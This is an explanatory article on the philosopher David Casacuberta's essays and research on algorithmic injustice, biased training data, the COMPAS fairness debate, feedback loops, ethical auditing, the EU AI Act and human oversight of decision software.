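# David Casacuberta on AI ethics in Spanish and Catalan public debate

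## Who David Casacuberta is and where he speaks about AI

David Casacuberta Sevilla is a philosopher of science at the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona (UAB). He studies how artificial intelligence affects society and the way people think, and he writes and teaches about it for people outside philosophy, including hospital managers, designers and readers of cultural magazines. Most of this work concerns machine learning, software that finds statistical patterns in past examples and uses them to classify or predict new cases. Banks, courts and hospitals use such software to make or inform decisions about people. Since at least 2017, Casacuberta has publicly asked when those decisions are unjust and which should be left to people.

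### Career

Casacuberta took his first degree at UAB in 1991 and his doctorate there in 1997, with a thesis called *¿Qué es una emoción?* ("What is an emotion?"). He has a master's degree in cognitive science and language, according to *David Casacuberta*, a staff profile from EINA, the Barcelona design school where he also teaches.

He then turned to internet culture with *Creación colectiva*, whose subtitle gives its thesis that on the internet, the creator is the public. EINA lists a 2018 edition published by Gedisa. The book won the Epson Foundation's Eusebi Colomer prize for an essay on the social, anthropological, philosophical or ethical side of the new technological society. With Marco Bellonzi, he also won first prize for net.art (art made for the internet) in Ingenio 400, a competition that Spain's Ministry of Culture helped to organise. According to his biography on CCCB Lab, the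 online magazine of Barcelona's centre for contemporary culture, he co-directed a master's degree in web design and project direction at ELISAVA, another of the city's design schools.

He still draws on that period when he talks about AI. At a public conversation in 2024, he recalled a time when people built the internet together for purposes that interested them. He complained that the same people now upload pictures that Meta, Google and OpenAI use to train their systems.

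By 2017 he was writing about algorithms and justice. He did much of his later academic work with Ariel Guersenzvaig, who teaches at ELISAVA and works on the ethics of design. Their 2019 article in *AI & Society* discusses justice in algorithm-based processes, drawing on Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher known for his criticism of early AI. In 2021, UAB's press published Casacuberta's own book, *La era de Casandra*. In a 2022 article with Cristian Moyano-Fernández, he and Guersenzvaig proposed that engineers should document how the key concepts behind a machine-learning system shaped its design.

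Health now takes up much of his research. From October 2020 to October 2023 he worked on a team led by Àngel Puyol, a philosopher at the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona (UAB). The team looked for bias in the algorithms used for triage and location during the COVID-19 pandemic, and eleven of its members, including Casacuberta, published an ethical assessment of those systems in *Big Data and Society* in June 2023. In April 2025 he was the sole author of a short article on the ethics and philosophy of AI in breast disease, published in a Spanish journal for breast specialists. The UAB also lists him as an investigator on two projects that run to the end of 2028, one on the politics and ethics of public health and the other on generative AI.

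### Essays, talks and courses

Casacuberta sets out his views for a general public most fully in three essays. The first, "Algorithmic Injustice", was on CCCB Lab by 14 March 2017, the date of the first reader comment. He replied to commenters in Catalan two days later. One of them, Ramon Crehuet, had objected that he put too much blame on the difficulty of understanding algorithms, since a single mother in a poor neighbourhood struggled to get credit long before machine learning. Casacuberta agreed, and wrote that opacity was not the main source of injustice but an extra one that people tend to overlook. The exchange helps show how firmly he held his point about opacity in 2017.

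He returned to the subject on CCCB Lab in a second, undated essay that refers to the first. In it he attacks technological solutionism, the belief that social and political problems come from human inefficiency and that technology can fix them. The third essay, *Inteligencia artificial y la búsqueda de una sociedad más justa* ("Artificial intelligence and the search for a more just society"), is in Spanish with an English abstract. Casacuberta proposes a new profession in it, the ethical auditor, who would examine decision systems to establish whether their results are just. He wrote it for issue 113 of *Telos*, the magazine of the Telefónica foundation, and he cites books from 2019, so it dates from that year or later.

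Essays like these are the best evidence of what he thinks, because he chose the examples and had time to settle the wording. But their age limits them. None of the three covers software that writes text or holds a conversation, so anyone who quotes them as his opinion of today's chatbots is guessing.

A few dated texts record his later views, but they vary in value as evidence. The last 2023 issue of the philosophy journal Daimon included five articles on AI, data and objectivity, which Casacuberta and Guersenzvaig edited and introduced. In the introduction, they mention ChatGPT but mainly criticize "dataism", the idea that science can do without theories and reach value-free knowledge if it has enough data. They also find much popular philosophy about AI either apocalyptic or banal. The introduction is good evidence of what Casacuberta was willing to sign in 2023, but because it was written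 jointly, it is weaker evidence of what he would emphasize if he wrote alone.

In the same year he wrote the editorial for number 199 of the magazine *Mosaic*, under the English title "Just a little bit of history repeating". UAB's database lists it twice, once with a Catalan form of the title and once with a Spanish one. It also classifies the piece as peer-reviewed research, a doubtful label for an editorial.

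His most recent essay for a wide readership dates from December 2025. It appeared in *Filopolítica*, in which the political consultant Gutiérrez-Rubí (2025) collected pieces by four philosophers to mark forty years of his firm, ideograma. Casacuberta's contribution is a fifteen-page essay in Spanish on "the myth of algorithmic objectivity" and its risks for democracy. According to Gutiérrez-Rubí's introduction, Casacuberta argues that neither data nor algorithms are neutral, and that a fascination with technical efficiency cannot replace democratic judgement and control by citizens. This closely matches what Casacuberta wrote for CCCB Lab years earlier, so his view on neutrality, at least, seems not to have changed. However, this is an editor's paraphrase of a few lines, in an introduction that is warm about every contributor, so it is safer as evidence of his subject than of his reasoning.

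Casacuberta also gives talks, though few are well documented. Mozilla Festival's *David Casacuberta Sevilla* (2021) is his speaker's page for the festival, which the makers of the Firefox browser held from 8 to 19 March 2021, and it lists no session title. Museu de l'Art Prohibit's *How can we challenge the algorithm?* (2024) gives more detail about 25 April 2024, when he spoke with the artist Daniel García Andújar at the museum, which is in Barcelona and devoted to censored art. It is the museum's own account and includes quotations in English. Casacuberta said that companies build profiles of people from what they do online, and that others can use those profiles for political manipulation, as he thought had happened with Brexit. He added that, without human creativity, algorithms make everything more alike. He and García Andújar both advised people to vary what they do online so that they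 become harder to profile.

Casacuberta's remarks on stage deserve some caution. The museum quotes him as saying that an algorithm "will always do the same bias", which on its own makes him sound more pessimistic than he is. In the *Telos* essay, he writes more carefully that it is much easier to find and correct a bias in an algorithm than in the mind of a judge. The two statements are compatible, since a fault that repeats exactly is easy to catch.

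Besides his posts at UAB and EINA, Casacuberta has taught on postgraduate courses in cultural management, contemporary art theory and the design of digital technology. He also sits in the working group on ethics, security and regulation at BioInformatics Barcelona, an association that offers a course on big data and AI, partly online and partly in person. The course is for public health and hospital managers from Spain's autonomous communities, the regions that run the country's public health services. Of his audiences, these managers probably have the most direct power over the use of AI. Casacuberta wrote and presented the material on ethics and on epistemology (the study of what counts as knowledge). A syllabus can show which problems a teacher thinks students should meet first, but not the teacher's opinions about them.

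Searches for Casacuberta's name in Spanish and Catalan turn up no newspaper columns or press interviews, even since 2023, when AI was rarely out of the news. Radio and television are harder to search by name, and he may well have spoken there. The available record of his public views rests mainly on essays and teaching, and describing him as a regular voice in the press would require articles that these searches did not find.

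### How past decisions become predictions

Nearly all of this material assumes that the reader knows roughly what machine learning does. In the 2017 essay, Casacuberta explains it by first comparing a traditional program to a recipe, with a list of ingredients and instructions to follow in order. Machine learning is more like telling someone to open the fridge, see what is there, find some pans and make dinner for six. The programmer sets the goal and supplies the material, and the software works out the steps.

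His main example is a bank loan. The programmer compiles a file of people who asked for loans in the past, recording their age, sex, average wage, taxes, city and neighbourhood, whether they repaid, and how often they were late. The software applies statistical formulas to look for combinations of these facts that went together with repayment, then uses them to calculate the probability that a new applicant will repay. It processes strings of numbers without any concept of a wage or a neighbourhood, and keeps whatever pattern gives the right answer most often.

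A bank can also have the software imitate its loan officers by predicting their decisions. Suppose the file holds 1,000 old applications, 800 from a neighbourhood called North and 200 from one called South. Officers approved 624 of the applications from North, or 78%, and 96 of those from South, or 48%. If neighbourhood is the only information about each applicant, the software's best prediction is a score of 78% for every new applicant from North and 48% for every new applicant from South. If the bank then accepts anyone who scores above 50%, everybody from North gets a loan and nobody from South does.

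Now suppose the officers were prejudiced. They approved 80% of applicants from the ethnic majority but only 40% of those from a minority, although both groups repaid equally well. This is bias in the relevant sense, because the officers consistently disfavored a group for reasons unrelated to what the decision is supposed to measure. Suppose also that 160 of the 200 minority applicants lived in South, along with 40 applicants from the majority. These numbers produce exactly the approval rates above.

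Deleting ethnicity from the file would not remove the bias in the example, because the bank's software already used only the neighbourhood. Neighbourhood served as a proxy, a piece of data from which a system can infer a trait missing from the record. In *Telos* Casacuberta makes the same point about courts: if judges took ethnic origin into account, knowingly or not, a program that learns from their rulings can infer it from a person's neighbourhood, first name and surname.

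The proxy is crude, and in this case it widens the gap between the two groups. The officers had approved 80 of the 200 minority applicants. Given the same applications, the software approves only the 40 who live in North. Majority approvals rise from 640 out of 800 to 760, so the gap in approval rates grows from 40 percentage points to 75. The software also rejects the 40 majority applicants from South because of where they live. A real file has dozens of columns and the effect would seldom be so stark, but more columns also mean more possible proxies.

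Casacuberta's own version of the loan example, in which the software predicts repayment rather than the officers' verdict, avoids only part of this problem. A bank knows who repaid only among the people it lent to, so the officers' past decisions still partly determine whose records are in the data. Casacuberta also thinks accuracy is not enough. He accepts that software may be statistically correct when it turns down a single mother from a poor neighbourhood, but he asks whether the decision is fair.

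## His essays on biased data and unjust decisions

### The claim that algorithms are neutral

In his second essay for CCCB Lab, *Bias in a Feedback Loop: Fuelling Algorithmic Injustice*, Casacuberta challenges a possible defence of the bank, that its software did nothing wrong because the prejudice came from the loan officers. The University of Barcelona's UNESCO Chair in Bioethics gives the Catalan title as *Biaix en bucle*. The essay probably dates from the first half of 2018. CCCB Lab lists it next to Éric Sadin's article "World Siliconization", which apparently came just after it, and that article appears among events from mid-2018 in CCCB's online archive, *Talks, interviews and articles*.

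He attributes the defence to technological solutionists. In his summary, they argue that people, not machines, produced the bias in the courts. An algorithm, they say, is like a knife, neither just nor unjust, and the responsibility lies with whoever uses it. At worst, software will preserve an existing injustice, and engineers can write more software to detect and remove it. He says solutionists then usually ask the public to let them work in peace. Casacuberta quotes nobody who holds this whole position, so it is best read as a composite.

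He answers the knife comparison by saying that nobody makes a knife in the abstract. A scalpel is made for surgery, even though someone could kill with it. The guillotine was made only to cut off heads, and he thinks anyone who defended its neutrality by halving watermelons with it would be playing with words. His example from software is Volkswagen, whose programmers made certain diesel cars appear to pollute less than they did.

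These examples show that a tool can have an ethical purpose built into it, but they aren't enough for his argument. Volkswagen's programmers meant to deceive, whereas a bank that wants to predict repayment has a purpose most people would accept, and its software can still treat applicants unfairly. The argument from design is stronger when it concerns what the designers choose to predict or preserve. *Can AI create a more just world?*, a later CCCB Lab article by another writer that quotes Casacuberta, gives a good example. In 2020 Ofqual, the British exam regulator, wanted grades to follow the pattern of earlier years, so its algorithm took account of each school's past results. It lowered the teachers' grades in 40% of cases, and strong students at schools with fewer resources lost marks because of where they studied, which could happen without anyone at Ofqual being prejudiced.

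Dellunde, Pujol and Vitrià (2023), in *Cerrando una brecha* ("Bridging a gap"), argue more generally that an algorithm is an intentional technology and therefore open to bias. Their article is one of the five that Casacuberta and Guersenzvaig edited for Daimon. In their introduction, the two editors extend the argument against neutrality from courts and banks to science. Their main example of dataism is Chris Anderson's 2008 essay *The End of Theory*. They contrast it with the usual account of discovery, in which scientists start from a conjecture grounded in theory and earlier data and then test it.

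One of the editors' examples is software that learns to detect melanomas from huge numbers of photographs, with no prior model of what a melanoma is. But in the usual method, somebody who knows what a melanoma is must first label the photographs, so the process is less free of theory than it looks. The editors could have developed this point further. They also admit that dataism is a mentality, perhaps an ideology, with no settled body of academic theory behind it, so it is hard to say how many scientists their criticism applies to.

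The articles the editors chose are less hostile to machine learning than the introduction might suggest. Gustavo Esparza and Daniel Martínez examine AlphaGo, the program that beat a world champion at the board game Go, and conclude that such systems can be a special resource for testing hypotheses. The other four articles are about bias and cover conservation biology, hate speech, automated discrimination and museums. The editors conclude from Cristian Moyano-Fernández's article on conservation that one has to ask, case by case, which biases matter in each field. Casacuberta's claim about feedback loops should also be examined case by case.

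### When a biased decision feeds the next one

Casacuberta thinks the weakest part of the solutionists' case is their fallback claim that software can at worst keep things as unjust as they are. A system that learns from biased examples calculates biased probabilities, and people act on them. Their decisions make the world slightly more unequal, and the next calculation uses statistics from that world. He compares this to the feedback from an electric guitar left beside its amplifier, which gets louder until it hurts.

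Some invented figures show how this could work. Suppose 10% of borrowers in group A default on their loans and 12% in group B. The bank refuses each group at twice its default rate, so it refuses 20% of applicants from A and 24% from B. Suppose also that refusals damage people's finances, perhaps by pushing them towards more expensive credit, and that a group's default rate rises by half a point for every point of refusals above 20%. Group A stays at 10%. Group B's refusals are 4 points above 20%, so its default rate rises by 2 points, to 14%. The bank then refuses 28% of B, and the default rate rises by another 4 points, to 18%. The gap between the groups' default rates has grown from 2 points to 4 and then to 8, even though the bank kept the same rule and used correct figures each time.

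If refusals do not affect later defaults, B stays at 12% and the gap stays at 2 points, however often the bank updates its software. The strength of the effect matters too. If people recover between rounds, so that refusals always push B's rate up from 12%, and refusals add only a quarter of the excess, the rate rises to 13%, 13.5% and 13.75%, then levels off at 14%. The gap doubles to 4 points and stops growing. Casacuberta writes that the system "will gradually become more and more unequal", which is too strong as a general claim, because the gap keeps growing only if decisions alter later data a lot.

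His essay mentions software that estimates whether a defendant should stay in detention until trial. The evidence is mixed on whether such detention increases later crime. Paul Heaton, Sandra Mayson and Megan Stevenson (2017) found that among people accused of minor crimes in Harris County, Texas, detention before trial was associated with about 30% more new felony charges over the following eighteen months. Will Dobbie, Jacob Goldin and Crystal Yang (2018) found no clear net effect on future crime in Philadelphia and Miami, though detention made a conviction more likely and formal employment less likely. Detention decisions could therefore plausibly influence later ones through criminal records, but the size of this effect probably varies from place to place.

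Decisions can also change the recorded data without changing anybody's behaviour. Police software sends officers to a district where it predicts crime, the officers record what they find, and those records feed the next prediction. Crimes in districts with fewer patrols are less likely to be recorded. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Danielle Ensign and colleagues, 2018) uses a mathematical model to prove that such a system can keep sending police to the same neighbourhoods regardless of the true crime rate. This result is the clearest support for Casacuberta's argument, and it holds even if the districts don't become more unequal.

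In *Cinco formas de discriminación algorítmica* ("Five forms of algorithmic discrimination"), the legal scholars Cervera and Obiol Anaya (2025) treat the negative feedback loop as a separate form from biased correlations and proxies. They also describe a cycle, taken from a survey by Ninareh Mehrabi and colleagues, in which bias passes from data to algorithm to user and back into the data. The user can break this cycle, as when a judge ignores a risk score. Loops can also reduce bias. If a bank lends to some people whom its software would refuse, and they repay, the next version can learn from them.

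Casacuberta could have rebutted the solutionists without relying on a feedback loop. In the bank that imitated its loan officers, a single round of predictions widened the gap in approvals because the bank turned percentages into a yes or a no. Jieyu Zhao and colleagues (2017) measured a similar effect in image recognition. Men were 33% of the people cooking in a set of training photographs, but only 16% in the labels that the trained model produced.

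### What COMPAS can prove

In *Telos*, Casacuberta bases his argument on COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a program US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. Cervera and Obiol Anaya explain that it draws on 137 items of information and gives a score from 1 to 10. Its use extends beyond bail to sentencing, as in the Loomis case, where a Wisconsin court took a COMPAS report into account.

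Casacuberta reports that ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, found the COMPAS program much more favourable to white defendants than to Black ones on bail. In his example, COMPAS rated a white man with several armed robberies low risk and gave the highest score to a young Black man who had committed only minor offences. He concludes that if the data really capture the criteria American courts use for bail, one has to admit that the system is racist.

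ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation by Julia Angwin and colleagues, in May 2016. The reporters obtained the risk scores of people whom Broward County, Florida, had assessed in 2013 and 2014, and matched them to public criminal records to see who was charged with a new crime within two years. They treated a score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending. Their main comparison covers 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants.

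| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Scored 5 or more | 59% | 35% |
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Scored 5 or more, among those who did not reoffend | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Scored below 5, among those who did reoffend | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Reoffended, among those who scored 5 or more | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica's headline finding, in the third row, was that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a score that predicted they would. The economist Matias Barenstein (2019) later found that ProPublica had kept too many reoffenders in its data, which inflates the figures in the second and last rows. The error rates in the third and fourth rows still hold after the correction.

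Casacuberta's summary is imprecise in places. ProPublica tested risk scores and did not measure who got bail. He also seems to have combined two pairs of defendants from the article into one. ProPublica compared the white man with the armed robberies to an eighteen-year-old Black woman who scored 8, and the Black man who scored 10 to a white man with one attempted burglary. Other writers make errors too. Cervera and Obiol Anaya write that COMPAS made Black people twice as likely to be rated high risk, but that ratio holds only among those who did not reoffend. CCCB Lab says the program "always" gave Black and Hispanic defendants a higher probability of committing crimes than white ones, but about two in five of the Black defendants scored below 5.

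A more serious problem for his argument is that he presents COMPAS as software trained on judges' earlier decisions. Northpointe, the company that developed it, built the recidivism score to predict a new misdemeanour or felony within two years of the assessment. Because the score was not built to predict judges' bail rulings, it can't reveal the criteria those judges use. The score can still be biased, since a new charge depends on where the police look as well as on what a person does. If officers arrest Black people more often for the same conduct, the score will reproduce that disparity. His general point about biased data still holds, but the likely source of the bias is the police more than the judges. The questionnaire does not ask about race, which fits what he writes about proxies.

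He then imagines courts everywhere using such programs and training new versions on the old ones' decisions, in the style of AlphaGo. The comparison is more worrying than he suggests. A program that learns from its own games of Go is regularly corrected by wins and losses, but one that learned only from its own bail decisions would have nothing to correct it. Even so, the bias would not necessarily keep growing. If the bank that approved everyone from North and nobody from South retrained on those decisions, it would go on doing the same.

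### Two meanings of a fair score

Northpointe replied to ProPublica in July 2016. Its researchers argued that a fair score should mean the same thing for every defendant, and COMPAS did well by that test. Among defendants with a score of 5 or more, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended. The researchers said that error rates should be expected to differ when one group reoffends more often than the other.

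Northpointe was right on the arithmetic. Imagine two groups of 1,000 people, in which 500 and 300 respectively will reoffend. A test flags 60% of the future reoffenders in each group, and 60% of the people it flags in each group do reoffend. In the first group it correctly flags 300 people and wrongly flags 200 of the 500 who will not reoffend, a false alarm rate of 40%. In the second it correctly flags 180 and wrongly flags 120 of the 700 who will not reoffend, a rate of about 17%. The test treats both groups identically by two reasonable standards but very differently by a third, the false alarm rate.

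Alexandra Chouldechova (2017), a statistician, gave the general formula in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*. Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends, *v* the share of flagged people who reoffend, and *m* the share of reoffenders whom the test misses. Then

false alarm rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*).

If *v* and *m* are the same for two groups but *p* differs, the false alarm rates must also differ. Designers can equalise those rates only by letting *v* or *m* differ between the groups.

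Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan (2016) proved a related result for scores that express a probability, without any cut-off between high and low. They considered three conditions. In each group, the share of people with a given score who reoffend should match that score. The average score should be the same in both groups among people who go on to reoffend, and also among those who do not. No score can meet all three conditions unless it predicts perfectly or the groups reoffend at equal rates.

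So the figures alone cannot prove that COMPAS is racist, nor can Northpointe's reply prove that it is fair. A defendant who would not have reoffended has good reason to care about false alarms, and a judge has good reason to want a score of 7 to mean the same for everyone. Both ProPublica and Northpointe also relied on recorded crime, and if those records are skewed, so is the difference in reoffending that Northpointe's defence depends on. The proofs do support Casacuberta's case against the solutionists, because someone must still choose which of these measures an automatic bias-removal program should equalise.

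### Finding bias and removing it

In the feedback-loop essay, Casacuberta calls the solutionist answer, which includes software that finds and removes bias, "basically wrong". In his *Telos* essay, he treats bias as easier to find and correct in an algorithm than in a judge. The two positions are mostly compatible because in *Telos* a human ethical auditor does the correcting, using the software's regularity to find faults.

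The conflict over judges is sharper. In the earlier essay he counts it in their favour that they must explain their decisions, so that others can examine and appeal them. In *Telos* he describes their bias as the kind that is hard to find. Both can be true, because they concern different tasks. A written ruling helps one defendant contest one decision, but it is much less useful for discovering that a judge treats two groups differently over ten years, since a biased judge can give respectable reasons every time. By contrast, ProPublica could compare thousands of scores within months, but a defendant can learn very little from a single score of 8 about what went wrong.

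Evidence from American hospitals supports the *Telos* version. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied software that selected patients for extra care by predicting their costs. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, the software underestimated how ill the Black patients were. The researchers then worked with the manufacturer on a version that also predicted health, which reduced the measured bias by 84%. But they had the program's inputs, its predictions and the patients' later records, which outsiders rarely get. Northpointe, for example, kept its formula secret, and ProPublica had to request the scores under Florida's public records law.

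Automatic methods have worked better than the feedback-loop essay suggests. Ensign and colleagues showed that the policing loop can be corrected by adjusting the records fed into the system to account for where officers have patrolled. An article in Telos describes computer scientists' work on measuring bias and uncertainty, including multicalibration, a technique that checks whether predictions are reliable across many overlapping groups. But Cervera and Obiol Anaya report that rebalancing the training data can improve a model's performance while making it less fair, and that some methods for reducing bias also make models less fair in some settings. They judge that all these methods reduce bias without eliminating it.

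Nor does consistency prove that algorithms are fairer than people. CCCB Lab published the argument that they are fairer because they always give the same answer to the same data, whereas a judge's decision may vary with mood. That consistency is a real advantage for an auditor, but people harmed by a biased rule would at least sometimes get a favourable decision from an erratic judge.

*Impact assessment of human algorithm feedback loops*, a review from the Social Science Research Council in New York, contains the more radical objection that reducing bias is too small an aim. Its example is Chicago's Strategic Subjects List, which the review describes as deliberately designed to direct police towards people who already had more contact with them. On that view, the list reflected existing police contact, so it makes little sense to call it biased. Casacuberta's guillotine makes the same point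 better than his discussion of biased data does, because an auditor who checked only whether the Chicago list was accurate could approve it without questioning its purpose.

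## Which decisions he would leave to people

### A test for automation

Even an unbiased program can be the wrong thing to make a decision. Casacuberta's test, given at the end of his feedback-loop essay for CCCB Lab, is whether the answer follows directly from data. He would therefore leave the maximum weight a bridge can bear to engineers and their algorithms. People settle other questions, such as whether the design of a social network respects diversity, by appealing to reasons, so he wants a team of people at the end of the chain of decisions, despite their mistakes, emotions and ideological biases.

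He calls this criterion simple, but it is hard to apply even to the bridge. Engineers can calculate roughly when a beam will fail, but the weight limit on the road sign is lower because somebody chose a safety margin, weighing the price of steel against the chance of a collapse. Data can settle the failure point but not the size of the margin, so the criterion works better on parts of a decision than on the whole.

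Ranking patients for scarce treatment is much harder. *Ethical assessments and mitigation strategies for biases in AI-systems* (De Manuel, Delgado and colleagues, 2023), which Casacuberta co-wrote, separates predicting a risk from judging how much risk is tolerable. That judgment depends on ethical, political and cultural values. Suppose a hospital has one ventilator and two patients. Ana has a 60% chance of surviving without it and an 80% chance with it, and if she survives she can expect ten more years of life. Berta has a 10% chance without it and a 45% chance with it, and because of a disability she can expect only five more years if she survives.

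Ana is more likely to survive on the ventilator, but it would raise Berta's chance of survival more, by 35 percentage points against 20. Ana would gain more expected years of life, 2 against 1.75. Software could estimate all these figures, but more data would not settle which ranking the hospital should use. De Manuel and colleagues imagine a system that rations ventilators by life expectancy and quality of life. It achieves its public health aim but systematically denies ventilators to disabled people, which they call immoral.

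The predictions can also raise moral questions. Diabetes worsens the outlook for COVID-19 patients, so a program designed to maximise survival will probably give patients with diabetes lower priority. But de Manuel and colleagues point out that some patients avoid insulin because their community believes it damages the organs. Even if the forecast is accurate, those patients would then get lower priority partly because of their culture.

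Under Casacuberta's test, software could estimate Berta's chances, and people would choose the rule for ranking her. The test doesn't settle who should apply the rule. If a hospital had openly agreed to save as many lives as possible, a program could apply that rule to each patient, so his demand that people make the final decision needs a further argument.

### Causes and reasons

He takes that argument from the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright, who distinguished explanation from understanding. Causes explain how something came about, while reasons let others understand why somebody did it, given what that person believed and valued. A worn brake can cause a crash, whereas a driver who swerves to avoid a cyclist has a reason. In *Telos*, Casacuberta argues that social life depends on giving reasons, so statistical regularities cannot establish whether a decision is just. Somebody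 must be able to give their reasons for making that decision and not another.

Casacuberta's sequel to the feedback-loop essay was on CCCB Lab by June 2018. It opens with an imaginary judge who finds a man guilty because of his first name, age, neighbourhood and school grades. Casacuberta compares the judge to HART (Harm Assessment Risk Tool), a program that police in Durham, England, used to predict who would reoffend. He writes that even if HART were always right, it would be incompatible with our idea of justice. Crediting Wittgenstein, he adds that a judge who looked only for causes would acquit everyone, because every crime has a cause in the offender's childhood or brain.

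The imaginary verdict is outrageous because guilt depends on what a person did, and facts about people who resemble him do not show that he did it. HART, by contrast, sorted people the police had already arrested, to help officers decide who could join a rehabilitation programme instead of being prosecuted. When the law requires a forecast, as it does with bail, an accurate one is a good reason for a decision, and perfect accuracy would matter more than Casacuberta allows. A court would still have to decide how high a risk justifies jailing someone who is awaiting trial.

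### Moral intuition and written reasons

Casacuberta also appeals to intuition in the sequel. In 2016 Facebook removed the famous photograph of Kim Phúc, a naked nine-year-old fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam, after an algorithm classed it as possible pornography. He thinks measuring exposed skin could not have prevented the mistake, because understanding the picture requires knowing what war is and how a burning child feels. He quotes the American judge Potter Stewart, who could not define hard-core pornography but wrote, "I know it when I see it."

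He and Guersenzvaig gave a fuller account of such intuition in *Using Dreyfus' legacy to understand justice in algorithm-based processes* (2019). Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart described five stages in learning a skill. A novice follows rules whatever the context, and an advanced beginner starts to notice features of the situation. A competent person plans towards a goal. A proficient person sees the situation as a whole but still has to work out what to do, and an expert usually acts without deliberating. In ethics, a beginner follows a rule never to lie, while an expert lies or tells the truth depending on the situation.

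Casacuberta and Guersenzvaig amend this account. Chess players begin with rules, but children meet treachery and theft in fairy tales and cartoons long before anyone defines the words for them. A machine would therefore need more than rules, and learning from past decisions would only teach it past discrimination. They list four requirements:

- concepts with which to justify its decisions;
- enough autonomy to make sense of its surroundings, perhaps with artificial emotions;
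- pattern recognition that captures common moral judgements;
- a way to look at a situation from several perspectives.

They see nothing in the development of AI that rules out machines having these abilities. Casacuberta remains agnostic in the sequel, whereas Dreyfus was sure that machines could never have them.

The argument from intuition has become weaker. Language models learn from enormous numbers of stories and arguments, and a current one can explain soundly why the photograph of Kim Phúc is about the horror of war. This doesn't prove that they meet all four requirements, but it makes it risky to defend human judgement by pointing to what software fails to recognise. Stewart's remark is also hard to reconcile with von Wright, because a judge who says only that he knows it when he sees it gives a defendant as little to contest as a score does.

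In a later paper, *Justificatory explanations in machine learning*, Casacuberta, Guersenzvaig and Moyano-Fernández (2022) accept that people often act on intuition and find their reasons afterwards. Such reasons can still be useful, because other people can check whether they hold up. But a language model can also write persuasive reasons after the fact, for either verdict. The better argument for a human judge is that a person can answer for the decision. This argument would still hold if software improved further, and Casacuberta comes close to it when he praises courts for letting people examine and appeal rulings.

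The paper's main proposal, the justificatory explanation, applies earlier, when engineers design the system. It is a short document in which they explain how they understand the system's key concepts, how that understanding guided their choices, and why they think those choices were justified. The paper's example is an app that tracks snoring to protect its users' health. A team that sees health as normal biological functioning would compare users with others of the same age and sex, and collect data such as weight and heart rate. If the team sees health as a real ability to live a decent life, it may care more about housing and work, and may even conclude that snoring is the wrong thing to track.

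Casacuberta and colleagues think that the biological approach needs less sensitive data and produces more accurate models, but that it can overlook people whose circumstances make them ill. The broader approach includes abilities, such as being able to play, that are very hard to turn into numbers. Readers of the document don't have to agree with the team, as long as they can see its reasons. If a team wanted to detect criminal intent from the way people walk, it would have to explain how the two are connected, and a reviewer could reject the project at that point.

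This gives the essays' demand for reasons a practical form, since an engineer can write such a document and an auditor can read it. In *Justificatory explanations*, Guersenzvaig and Casacuberta (2023) offer the idea to public health experts, many of whom may find technical work on explaining AI inaccessible. But the document explains the design of a system, not any single decision. Berta could learn from it what the team meant by "benefit", but not why she scored low.

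### Auditors, citizens and the AI Act

In their 2019 paper, Casacuberta and Guersenzvaig wanted committees to examine algorithms until machines can judge fairness. The committees would have access to the code and the training examples, and would include computer scientists, experts in computer ethics and ordinary citizens, because everyone has some mastery of moral judgement. The later *Telos* essay replaces the committee with an ethical auditor.

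De Manuel and colleagues give auditors a broader role. Some audits examine the code and the reasons for a decision, while others examine its effects. Auditors usually arrive after the design is finished, though they could prevent problems by taking part earlier. De Manuel and colleagues warn that yes-or-no checklists oversimplify ethical choices, and they want independent public bodies to do some of the auditing. They welcome Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, but wonder whether it will escape market pressures. In his own proposal in *Telos*, Casacuberta doesn't say who would pay the auditor or what would happen after a bad report.

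Casacuberta wants AI specialists, humanities scholars, social organisations and the general public to debate and decide together which processes to automate. The ventilator case shows why engineers should not decide alone, since nothing in their training qualifies them to choose between saving more lives and saving more years of life. But he doesn't explain who would convene the debate, or what should happen if most people favoured a system that treated a minority unfairly.

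The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, turns parts of this programme into law. It lists high-risk uses, including credit scoring, exam marking, assistance to judges and emergency triage, rather than classifying decisions by whether they require reasons. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, override them and stop them. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. The preamble comes closest to Casacuberta's position in stating that the final decision in court must remain a human one.

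Article 86 of the AI Act gives people more than a justificatory explanation. Someone seriously affected by a decision can ask the organisation that made it for the main elements of the decision and the part the system played. Berta could use this right, because emergency triage is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. A woman whose mammogram was misread by the hospital's software could not, because the Act treats diagnostic software as a medical device, which Article 86 does not cover. The Act also requires less auditing and debate than Casacuberta calls for. Developers check their own compliance for most of the listed uses, and public bodies must assess the effects on fundamental rights but do not have to consult the people affected.

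Some of the Act's bans have applied since February 2025, including one on predicting that someone will commit a crime based on profiling alone. Under the 2024 text, the rules for listed high-risk uses, such as triage software, were to apply from August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products, such as diagnostic software and other medical devices, from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, respectively.

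### When reviewers defer to the machine

A person who makes the final decision may approve whatever the software recommends. The legal scholar Ben Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require, and that requiring it can make a flawed system look legitimate.

Experiments with doctors support him. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The most experienced radiologists chose the correct category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Among the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, doctors trained to use AI scored about 85% on diagnostic cases when a language model's advice was sound,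 and 73% when some of it contained deliberate errors.

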